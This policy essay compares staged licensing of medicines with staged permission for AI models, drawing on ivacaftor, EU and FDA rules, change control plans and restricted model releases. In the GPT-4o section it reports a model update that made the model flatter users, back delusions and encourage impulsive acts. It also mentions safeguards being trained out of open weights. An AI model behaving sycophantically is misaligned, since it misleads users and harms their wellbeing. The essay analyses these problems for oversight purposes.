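# Adaptive drug licensing as a template for staged AI deployment permissions

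## How adaptive licensing of medicines works

Adaptive licensing, also called adaptive pathways or staggered approval, is a planned way of approving a medicine in stages. A regulator first licenses the medicine for a narrow group of patients. The maker keeps collecting evidence while those patients take it, and the regulator widens, narrows or withdraws the licence as the results come in.

If governments permitted AI models in stages, as with medicines, a developer would at first offer a new model only to limited users or for limited uses, and would need evidence before expanding either. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) proposes part of this idea, adaptive regulation, for health tools built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Regulators would relax restrictions while trials show no harm, and restore them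 if later monitoring finds some. The paper cites as precedents the early licences that the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Japan grant to new drugs. Whether the template can be extended from health software to general-purpose AI depends on what its parts are and what each does for a medicine.

### The conventional licence

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of trials in people. In Phase I, researchers give it to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find doses they tolerate. In Phase II, they look for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, usually by assigning patients at random (a randomised controlled trial). The maker then submits the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the European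 Medicines Agency (EMA), on whose advice the European Commission grants licences. The regulator weighs the benefits against the risks for a stated indication, meaning the condition and patient group the licence would cover, and general use begins if the medicine is licensed.

Conventional licensing depends heavily on a single approval decision, which Hans-Georg Eichler called "the magic moment" in his slides *Adaptive Licensing* (2012). In the journal article *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Eichler and colleagues objected that an experimental therapy is supposed to become a fully vetted one overnight, though nobody has learned anything new about it that day. Approval does, however, change who takes the drug. MIT's *Gradual versus binary drug licensing process* (2012) points out that trials enrol fairly uniform people without complicating illnesses, while most approved drugs go to large, mixed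 populations in uncontrolled settings. The number of people taking the drug climbs fast, but under the conventional model their experience adds little to the evidence.

A single approval decision also forces regulators to choose when to make it. If they wait for strong evidence, some patients die before they can get the drug, but earlier approval exposes patients to drugs that may be useless or harmful. Campaigners for people with HIV brought this problem to prominence in the 1980s. Eichler's slides repeat an old complaint that the FDA approves drugs either too fast or too slowly.

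Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) argue in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* that the case for early access applies to slow diseases as well as rapidly fatal ones. They use the idea of a treatment window, which is the time between diagnosis and the point at which treatment can no longer help. The window is short for metastatic melanoma and very long for inherited high cholesterol. But if the number of new cases holds steady from year to year, each year of delay means that one annual cohort of patients misses the window, whichever disease they have. A flu pandemic is an exception because the cases bunch together. The argument does not show that any particular drug works, and Eichler and colleagues reject the view that desperate need is enough to justify a licence.

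### The definition and the cycle

Adaptive licensing was meant to resolve this dilemma by replacing the single approval decision with several. The idea had circulated earlier as "progressive licensing", the name of a Health Canada framework. NEWDIGS, a consortium of regulators, companies, insurers and patients that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then hosted, developed it into something a regulator could try out, according to Palm, Phares and Hirsch (2025) in *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*.

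The 2012 article gives the standard definition of adaptive licensing as "a prospectively planned, flexible approach to regulation of drugs and biologics" (biologics are medicines made from living sources). In repeated phases, researchers gather evidence to reduce uncertainty, the regulator evaluates it, and the licence changes accordingly. The aim is to do the most good for public health by balancing timely access against the need for adequate, evolving information on benefits and harms. "Prospectively planned" is the most important part of the definition. The parties agree on how the licence will develop before the first patient gets a prescription. Regulators already altered licences after approval, but they did so as makers applied for new indications or new dangers came to light.

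The cycle starts with the choice of that first group. The drug maker shows a benefit in a well-defined subpopulation, typically people with a serious unmet need, and then runs studies in others. A conventional maker instead asks for the broadest indication it can get and looks at subgroups later, if at all. Trials in patients who are likely to respond can be smaller because the expected effect is larger, but small trials miss rare side effects.

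Under adaptive licensing, the regulator must still find that expected benefits outweigh expected risks for the patients in question, but it can be less certain of this. Eichler and colleagues contrast clear and convincing evidence with a balance of probabilities backed by continuous monitoring. Rob Hemmings of the British medicines regulator wrote in the slides *EMA Adaptive licensing* that early access means either a smaller target population or greater uncertainty. Two companies in a later European trial of the approach, described by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), illustrate these options. Pluristem Therapeutics planned a cell therapy for one subgroup of patients with critical limb ischaemia, a severe loss of blood flow to the limbs, before moving on to other subgroups. Immunocore planned to seek a conditional licence for a drug against a rare eye cancer that had spread,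 and to convert it to a full licence once a longer trial succeeded. A company can also combine the two strategies.

Before a medicine is licensed, its maker and the regulator agree on a plan for which studies will follow and by when, including a confirmatory study if the early evidence leaves the benefit itself in doubt. Ideally, the bodies that pay for medicines, or advise on whether they are worth their price, join the discussion, because patients in most countries cannot get an expensive drug through regulatory approval alone. The EMA's press release *Adaptive pathways* states that the plan binds the maker once the licence is granted. In many fields, conventional licensing decisions rest almost entirely on randomised trials. Adaptive licensing also uses patient registries, health records and trials in everyday practice. Eichler and colleagues want these to complement randomised trials,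 not replace them.

Monitoring for harms (pharmacovigilance) begins once the first patients take the drug, and their experience adds to the evidence. Access grows more slowly than after a conventional approval. Regulators can require special training for prescribers or limit who may prescribe, and insurers can require authorisation before they pay. Without such limits, doctors can prescribe the drug outside its indication (off-label use), which would undo the initial restriction on its use.

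Better monitoring is supposed to make the looser start safe. Eichler and colleagues distinguish a drug's inherent risk, the chance of harm in a given setting, from its realised risk, the number of people it harms before anyone acts. Around 1960, some 10,000 babies worldwide had been born with malformed limbs before doctors connected the malformations with thalidomide. In 2005, three cases were enough to link natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a rare brain infection, and after the 2009 flu pandemic, a Swedish investigation into narcolepsy following vaccination began with six reports. The comparison is encouraging, but Eichler and colleagues concede that the cases are hand-picked, and all of them involve harms that stand out. A drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks among diabetics, who already have many, would still be hard to catch.

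At each review the regulator compares the new evidence with the plan. It widens the indication if results are good in a further group of patients, and narrows it or ends the licence if they are bad. Without a credible power to restrict or withdraw a licence, adaptive licensing would amount to earlier licensing. Eichler and colleagues treat this power as a condition of the approach, since uncertainty is tolerable only if it is temporary, but they admit that taking a drug away from patients can be politically difficult.

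### Ivacaftor

In 2015, Eichler and colleagues used ivacaftor (brand name Kalydeco), a cystic fibrosis drug from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, as their example. Cystic fibrosis is a hereditary disease in which faults in the CFTR gene impair a channel that carries chloride through cell membranes, and the lungs gradually fail. Researchers know of more than 1,900 mutations in the gene, some of them harmless. Ivacaftor holds the channel open for longer, but how much that helps depends on the mutation, so patients fall into many small groups, each with its own balance of benefit and risk.

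The first licence covered a single mutation, G551D, in patients aged six and over. The FDA granted it in January 2012 and the EU followed later that year. Four to five per cent of patients carry G551D, according to *Cystic Fibrosis Treatment*. One of the first trials followed just 161 patients for 48 weeks, but the effect was large. *State of the Art on Approved Cystic Fibrosis Transmembrane Conductance Regulator (CFTR) Modulators* reports a 10.6-point improvement in lung function by week 24, on a scale where 100 is the level expected of a healthy person, and 55% fewer flare-ups.

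In 2014 the EU added eight mutations that impair the channel in a similar way, and that December the FDA added another, R117H, according to *Targeted therapies to improve CFTR function in cystic fibrosis*. Clinical trials supported these additions but ruled out adding the mutation G970R, because patients with it did not improve on the drug. *One Size Does Not Fit All* attributes that result to a different defect that nobody had detected. By then the ten licensed mutations covered about 8% of patients.

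In May 2017 the FDA expanded ivacaftor's approval from 10 mutations to 33 without any new clinical data. The remaining mutations were so rare that trials were hardly practical, so the agency relied on laboratory tests of whether the drug restored function to each mutated channel. These tests also identified mutations that did not respond. *Epithelial vectorial ion transport in cystic fibrosis* explains that this was acceptable because a large amount of safety and efficacy data on the drug already existed. *Paediatric Thoracic Imaging in Cystic Fibrosis* reports that the minimum age for treatment also fell, to one month in the United States and Britain and four months in the EU.

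European regulators had agreed an evidence plan with Vertex in which the study method depended on the size of each patient group. The plan included randomised trials for some groups, crossover studies (in which the same patient takes the drug and the comparison in turn) for others, and uncontrolled series of cases where nothing better was possible.

Ivacaftor makes adaptive licensing look better than a typical drug would. It reached the market two years before Europe began to try out adaptive licensing, so its history resembles the policy but did not test it. Laboratory tests could replace a clinical trial, which is unusual. Each revision to the licence also widened it, so the case doesn't show how well a regulator would narrow one.

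### The legal tools and the European pilot

There has never been a separate adaptive licence. The approach arranges tools that regulators already have, including the ordinary procedure for amending a licence. In Europe the most important is conditional marketing authorisation, whose terms are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006). It is open to medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, for rare diseases, and for public health emergencies. The EMA's committee can recommend one on incomplete clinical data if four things hold:

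- the balance of benefit and risk is positive;
- the maker will probably be able to supply the missing data;
- the medicine meets an unmet medical need;
- the benefit to public health of having it now outweighs the risk of not yet knowing everything.

The conditional licence lasts one year at a time. It lists the studies the maker must complete and their deadlines, and the EMA publishes both. The maker applies for renewal six months before expiry, with an interim report, and sends safety reports at least twice a year. The package leaflet has to tell patients that the authorisation is conditional. Once the maker has met its obligations, it can receive a standard licence. Eichler and colleagues regard conditional licensing as close in spirit to adaptive licensing but narrower, because it deals with completing the evidence and does not by itself commit anyone to widening the patient group in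 stages.

Conditional licences were rare at first. Eichler counted six among the 69 new substances that went through the central European procedure in 2009–2011. By the end of 2023, regulators had granted 89 since 2006, 42 of them in the last four years of that period, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. A broad reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS in *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

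The American counterpart, accelerated approval, dates from 1992 and grew out of the HIV crisis. It lets the FDA approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA has used it most for cancer drugs, where the surrogate is often tumour shrinkage, which shows up long before any difference in survival. According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, accelerated approval made life-saving cancer drugs available a median of 3.1 years earlier. The maker must then run a confirmatory study, and under the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, the FDA may require that study to be under way before it approves the drug. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), the agency may use an expedited process to withdraw approval if the maker doesn't pursue the study diligently, the study fails to confirm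 the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or the maker promotes it with false claims. How reliably the promised evidence arrives is still an open question for European cancer drugs, according to *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026).

The EMA tried adaptive licensing in a pilot that ran from March 2014 to August 2016. It invited companies with medicines in development to propose a staged route to licensing, a binding plan to gather evidence after licensing, and a role for other parties, such as payers and patients. Companies submitted 62 applications. The EMA took 18 of them to in-depth meetings, and seven went on to formal scientific advice, six of those jointly with the bodies that assess value for money. The EMA judged most proposals unsuitable and directed those companies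 to conventional development.

The pilot produced planning advice, not licences, so it cannot show whether patients do better under adaptive licensing. It does show that few drug programmes suited the approach. While the pilot was still running, Hemmings reported that companies' proposals were generally sketchy on the value of their drugs and that the procedure took a lot of staff time. Payers, whose cooperation the approach depends on in theory, had by then taken part in one case. Critics also complained that the final report gave too little detail on the seven test cases (Medical Xpress, 2016).

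The EMA stated that adaptive pathways "is not a new route of marketing authorisation". Its guidance page, *Adaptive pathways*, adds that the standards for judging benefit and risk stay the same. After the pilot, the agency continued the approach through its ordinary joint advice to companies.

### How AI models reach users

Medicines go from a factory to a pharmacy, and the drugs discussed here require a doctor's prescription. AI models are distributed differently. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training on data. To run the model, someone loads those numbers onto suitable computers and sends it requests.

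With hosted access, the file stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. People send requests through a website or an app, or from their own software through a programming interface, and receive only the answers. The developer can decide who gets an account, keep records of requests, replace the model with a new version or switch it off. It can also add safeguards, measures that stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Some of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A developer may also run a trusted-access programme, which reserves a model or a capability for users it has vetted.

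Many people use a model through a deployer rather than directly from its developer. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own product or service, such as a bank's customer service or a software firm's program for hospitals. It pays the developer for access and accepts the developer's terms, but decides who its customers are and what the product does.

A developer can also publish the file. With open weights, anyone who has the hardware can download the model, run it privately and modify it, including by training away its safeguards. Copies remain in use even if the developer later removes the original.

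With these routes in view, each part of an adaptive licence has a candidate counterpart in AI.

| Part | Adaptive licence for a medicine | Candidate counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Thing licensed | A medicine for a stated indication | A version of a model, with its safeguards, for stated uses |
| First users | A narrow patient group with high need | Vetted users in a trusted-access programme |
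| Control of use | Prescribers, payers, limits on who may prescribe | Account checks, terms of use, classifiers |
| Evidence | Trials, then registries and health records | Tests before release, then records of monitored use |
| Pace | Wider indications at planned reviews | More users or uses at planned reviews |
| Later duties | Confirmatory studies, pharmacovigilance, narrowing or withdrawal | Further tests, incident reports, restricting or ending access |
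| Authority | A medicines regulator with legal powers | A government body, or the developer itself |

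## What is licensed: a fixed medicine and a model that changes

Adaptive licensing depends on evidence from one stage remaining valid at the next. Evidence about a medicine usually does, because the substance stays the same. The FDA could approve ivacaftor for more mutations without new trials partly because patients had been taking the same compound since 2012.

Because a drug's substance is fixed, researchers can pool results from everyone who takes it. If 300 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. This limit is three divided by the number of patients, and it holds with roughly 95% confidence. After 3,000 patients without a case, it falls to 1 in 1,000. But if the maker had altered the molecule after every 300 patients, researchers couldn't pool the ten groups without first showing that the alterations made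 no difference. Until then, the limit for the newest version would still be 1 in 100.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes the same point about regulators' data. Regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took a drug or received a hip implant only if the product and the experience are similar enough from one patient to the next. But the developer of a hosted AI model can replace it overnight without changing its name.

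### How regulators handle changes to a medicine

Medicines do change a little after licensing. A company may switch suppliers or move production to another factory, and regulators sort these variations by how much they could affect quality, safety or efficacy. Under EU rules dating from 2008, a company can make the most trivial changes and report them afterwards. It must announce other minor variations in advance and wait to hear whether the regulator objects. Major variations need approval before they take effect. They include new indications, so every widening of an adaptive licence in Europe goes through this procedure. A new strength or route of administration counts as an extension of the licence, which regulators assess much as they would a new application.

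Manufacturing changes matter most for biologics. Chemists can confirm that a small molecule like ivacaftor is the same as before, but living cells produce large proteins in slightly different forms, and a new process can shift the mixture. Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2004, makers therefore run a comparability exercise on the product before and after the change, starting with laboratory tests of its structure, purity and biological activity. If those tests leave doubt, the maker also runs studies in animals or people. The two versions may differ, but the maker must show that any differences do not harm safety or efficacy. If it does, the old clinical evidence still applies to the new product.

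Comparability testing works because scientists have a fair idea of which properties of a protein affect patients. A regulator of AI models would similarly need to know which properties of a model predict how it will behave with millions of users, but there is no generally accepted list of these yet.

### The conditions for approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell ask how well the drug regulator's methods would suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They focus on approval regulation, in which a regulator requires testing and can veto a product based on the results. These two powers strengthen each other. A company will run the tests the regulator wants, in the way the regulator wants, because it needs approval and because it has other products on the way and wants to stay in good standing.

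Several conditions make drug regulators' work easier. The law defines the product, and patents and high costs make it clear which firm is behind it. Researchers know most of what can go wrong and how to measure it. Liver damage from drugs, for example, has its own measurements and statistics. In the United States, a company must register a drug with the FDA before trying it on people, so the regulator knows that the trials are happening. Selling an unapproved drug in secret is hard because insurers pay only for listed products and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal manufacture. The number of firms is manageable, and doctors and other professionals do much of the day-to-day enforcement.

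Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. People all along the distribution chain can modify a model in ways that change its risks, and it is unclear which modifications create a new product. But a newly trained model might be so similar to an existing one that a regulator would have no reason to treat it as new. The leading developers are well known, but deployers also make decisions that affect safety, often without the developer's expertise or inside knowledge of the model. AI also has no equivalent of the prescriber.

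Risks are also harder to measure. People can describe some harms but have no basis for assigning them a probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Both methods tend to cover scenarios that people have already thought of.

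Observing developers is another weak point, because they face nothing like the scrutiny of banks, for which American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. A regulator might see the original model but not a modified one, or see every test but be misled because the tests missed a dangerous behaviour. Enforcement would be easier if training a frontier model still required huge data centres, because the companies that supply the computing power could notice the training. Cheaper training, or laboratories in countries with looser rules, would make a ban on unapproved models hard to enforce. Unlike a failed drug, which can sit safely on a shelf, an unreleased model carries some risk because someone might steal its weights.

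Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. The American food and drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave it no general power to block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could likewise help regulators learn how to define the product and which tests are informative. Carpenter and Ezell call this policy learning, and concede that its main weakness is that a severe harm might occur before regulators have learned enough.

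Policy learning addresses some of these problems better than others. Regulators can require disclosure, fund better tests and hire examiners, but they cannot expect developers to stop updating software. Often they would not want them to, since updates also fix faults. Regulators therefore need a way to handle changes to the product itself.

### How a deployed model changes

Developers seldom retrain a model from scratch. More often they train the existing weights further, on new examples or on new scores for the model's answers, which can change its abilities, its manner or both. They can also leave the weights alone and, in minutes, rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request.

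New tools change what a model can do, so a model that only answers questions about email poses different risks once it can send email. Carpenter and Ezell note that a model's risks can also change with the software built around it or with fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Deployers may do both. A developer can also adjust the safeguards without changing the model, for instance by making a classifier stricter. Anthropic changed a safeguard before its model Fable 5 returned to users.

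Some of these changes reach a product without any action by the company that sells it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers language models inside products such as clinical research platforms. The model's developer may release a new version, or someone may update the documents the model draws on for its answers. The product can then behave differently, and may fail tests it used to pass, even though its own code has not changed.

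With open weights, evidence about the original model may say little about the variants that other people make from it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An ordinary update to a model can go wrong, as one did at OpenAI in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The one it finished rolling out on 25 April made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

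OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to a combination of changes. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together they appear to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings also tend to favour agreeable answers.

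OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and it generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. It then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable test results and user responses, a decision it later called wrong.

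The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and took about a day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from first users to full reversal.

Hosted models suit staged permission better than drugs do in one respect, because no drug regulator could take a medicine back from every patient in a day. But the update had reached ChatGPT's general users within a day of the rollout starting, and restoring the old version could not undo advice people had already acted on. A slight rise in bad medical advice would probably have taken longer to find than flattery, which is easy to notice.

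The trial with a small number of users was itself a stage, but it did not stop the update because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model. In drug manufacturing terms, the company ran a comparability exercise that did not test the property that had changed. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

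### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device regulators already have a method for handling products that keep changing. An American device maker generally needs a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which slows software improvements. A predetermined change control plan, approved in advance, lists the changes a maker can make to an AI medical device without a new submission. The FDA introduced the idea in 2019, according to Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) in *FDA Oversight*, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

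The maker submits the plan along with the device, and the agency reviews both. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each one;
- an assessment of the effects, including benefits and risks.

The assessment must cover the changes both individually and together, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Updates may be automatic or manual and may apply to every device or only to those at a particular hospital, but all must stay within the device's intended use. A change generally needs a new submission if the plan does not describe it or the maker cannot carry it out as described.

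*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules. It recommends that the maker set pass marks in advance, and that these be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. A change that misses its mark does not go ahead. Rewriting the plan usually requires fresh authorisation, so a maker cannot simply lower the mark when an update fails.

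One of the FDA's examples, which StarFish Medical describes, is software that analyses the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software on data from real use to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, does not fall by more than an agreed margin.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the original software catches 95 of every 100 emergencies, the retrained version catches 94, and the margin is two percentage points. The measured loss is one point. The update passes if the test is large enough to put the true loss between 0.2 and 1.8 points, but fails if the test is so small that the true loss could be as high as three. The maker has to show that the update has not made the software much worse, so a lack of evidence counts against the maker. Changing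 the software to predict emergencies would require a new submission, because the device would be doing a different job.

Such plans exist, but little of their content is public. The FDA cleared one for an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, Apple listed the changes it might make to the algorithms and a procedure for verifying them.

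### The AI Airlock trial

Both devices do one narrow thing, so it is fairly clear what a worse version would look like. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried change control plans on a product closer to a chatbot. Its AI Airlock is a sandbox, a controlled setting where the regulator and product makers examine how the rules work in practice. For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency picked seven products from 51 applications. One of them, from NHS England, was Safe Summarisation, which uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes for clinicians.

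According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the tool's plan covered changes to its prompts, reference data, monitoring and underlying language model. Each type of change had its own triggers and evidence requirements, and a person had to sign it off. The team continuously monitored measures such as how often the tool invented facts and how complete its summaries were. It used the same measures to assess updates, and the process blocked any update that missed a threshold.

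The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* reports that the combination was effective. Monitoring could prompt an update and then show whether the tool still worked as intended. Because the team tested scenarios with synthetic data, the trial shows that the procedure can run but not whether it would catch a harmful update in a busy hospital.

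The most difficult question was whether a plan could cover replacing the underlying language model. The Safe Summarisation plan allowed for it, but delegates at an Airlock workshop in February 2026 were more cautious. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, they thought a plan could cover small changes to prompts but usually not a switch to another version of the underlying model. The programme report takes a middle position, in which a replacement may be major or minor depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and whether its reasoning works differently.

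The technical size of a change proved a poor guide to its importance. DeepX AI, a company with a tool for assessing suspicious skin lesions, gave the example of a clinic that stops asking a clinician to confirm the tool's results. The risk changes even though the model stays the same. MHRA found that even clinicians who still confirm the results may check a reliable tool less carefully as they get used to it.

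A language model can also stray from its intended use without any update. Tests of TORTUS, a tool meant to document medical consultations, found signs of possible out-of-scope output in about 39% of real notes when the tool had no active guardrails. Some of that output may have amounted to clinical advice. Numan, a weight-loss service, raised a related problem with memory. A chatbot that remembers a customer's symptoms and test results for months may drift from personal service into medical monitoring.

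Workshop delegates also worried that small changes could add up. In the intensive-care example, ten updates could each lose almost two points of sensitivity and still pass if the maker compared each version only with the one before. The software would then detect about 75 emergencies in 100 instead of 95. Delegates wanted plans to track the total change and set a threshold for reassessment. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects nobody can adequately monitor.

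British law does not yet reflect the trial. Draft regulations include a route for change control plans, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*. DAC Beachcroft says the proposed adoption date is December 2026 and the regulations are expected to take effect in June 2027.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea beyond medicine. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". The text adopted in 2024 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and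 documented at the outset do not count as substantial.

The EU has since given companies more time to meet some of the AI Act's obligations. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that device makers must still comply with both the Act and medical device law.

The requirement for a new assessment applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines for companies that modify another company's general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk, because someone can train away a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

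### Which updates a plan could cover

A plan for a medical device has a natural boundary in the device's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, but the uses permitted at each stage could serve as the boundary instead. If a developer may offer a model only to hospitals for summarising records, a regulator can define what counts as a worse summary and how much worse is acceptable. This gets harder as permission widens. Once a model is available to everyone for nearly everything, its permitted uses rule out almost no updates. A plan would then need other limits, such as on how much the model can help with a cyberattack and how often its safeguards fail.

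The table shows one possible place to draw the line. In each case, permission would cover a version of the model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, because changing any of them can change the risk.

| Change | A plan could cover | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rewording that passes the agreed tests | Instructions that open up a new use or remove a human check |
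| Further training | Training for a stated purpose that keeps the model within agreed limits | A gain in dangerous abilities beyond those limits, or an unexplained change in behaviour |
| Tools | Updates to tools the permission already includes | Tools that let the model take new kinds of action |
| Fine-tuning by deployers | Fine-tuning for listed purposes on the developer's own service, with tests afterwards | Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards, or that nobody can test |
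| Safeguards | Repairs and stricter settings | Looser settings |
| Underlying model | At most a close relative of the old model, for a narrow use | Any other replacement |

Under such a plan, OpenAI could have made the GPT-4o update without seeking approval, as further training for a stated purpose. The plan would have stopped the update only if someone had thought to include a test for sycophancy. This is the main weakness of planning changes in advance, and better paperwork will not fix it. Developers could reduce the danger by releasing even a planned update to a small group first and delaying it when testers have doubts they can't explain.

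Each update should also be compared with the version that originally received permission, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed. American medical device law already has a similar rule for a different purpose. A company can get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDA guidance, if the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its new device with the version of the older one that existed before any changes under the plan.

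When a model changes, its developer needs new evidence, but what it has already learned about its users and how people try to misuse the model remains useful. New observations also accumulate far faster than in medicine. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been five million people, enough to reveal even very rare harms within a week if the harms appear immediately and someone knows what to look for. But a developer that makes five major updates in a year may never observe any one version long enough to find harms that develop over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

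## Who gets access first, and for which uses

The first patients under an adaptive licence usually have a serious illness and no good treatment, so they have the most to gain and going without the drug is also dangerous. Suppose a drug saves 20 of every 100 patients with advanced disease but only one of every 100 with mild disease, and its side effects kill two of every 100 in either group. Treating 100 patients would save a net 18 lives in the first group and lose one in the second. A regulator would license the drug only for advanced disease, and could largely ignore its effects on people who don't take it.

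An AI developer can't rely on need in the same way, because the person with the most use for a model that breaks into computers may be a criminal. Developers that restricted their models in 2026 looked instead for trustworthy users. Those users also had to have good security, since a thief who steals an honest hospital's password also gets the hospital's access. Developers also looked for defensive value, meaning how many other people are safer when a user has the model. And they wanted to learn about problems, either from users' reports or from their own records of what users do.

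Choosing trustworthy users makes the first stage safer but less informative. If a developer picks people because they won't misuse a model, the developer learns little from their good behaviour about what will happen when someone tries to misuse it.

### Narrowing by user, use or capability

A staged permission can limit who uses an AI model and for what, much as an indication does for a medicine. It can also withhold some of the model's abilities.

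Narrowing by user means giving the model to only some people or organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability.

Narrowing by use means offering the model's help with only a particular task. Since August 2026, Claude Security, an Anthropic product that checks a company's code for flaws, has let business customers run its scans on a restricted model, Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't send Mythos 5 their own requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious person with direct access can steer a model toward harm, but someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to work with. A list of unfixed flaws would still help an attacker, so it matters that the product is meant for code the customer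 owns.

Narrowing by capability means everyone gets the model, but with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached the public in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Drug makers have no real equivalent, because they can't remove one effect of a pill for some patients.

OpenAI used a cruder version of the same method in 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released four versions of the model in stages, starting with the smallest. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research groups that studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

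In November OpenAI reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The intervals between releases gave researchers time to work, but the restriction was weak because OpenAI released open weights at each stage and could not have taken them back. Two Brown University graduates had also already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

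### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

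On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing and kept it off general sale. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for this work and promised a public report within 90 days.

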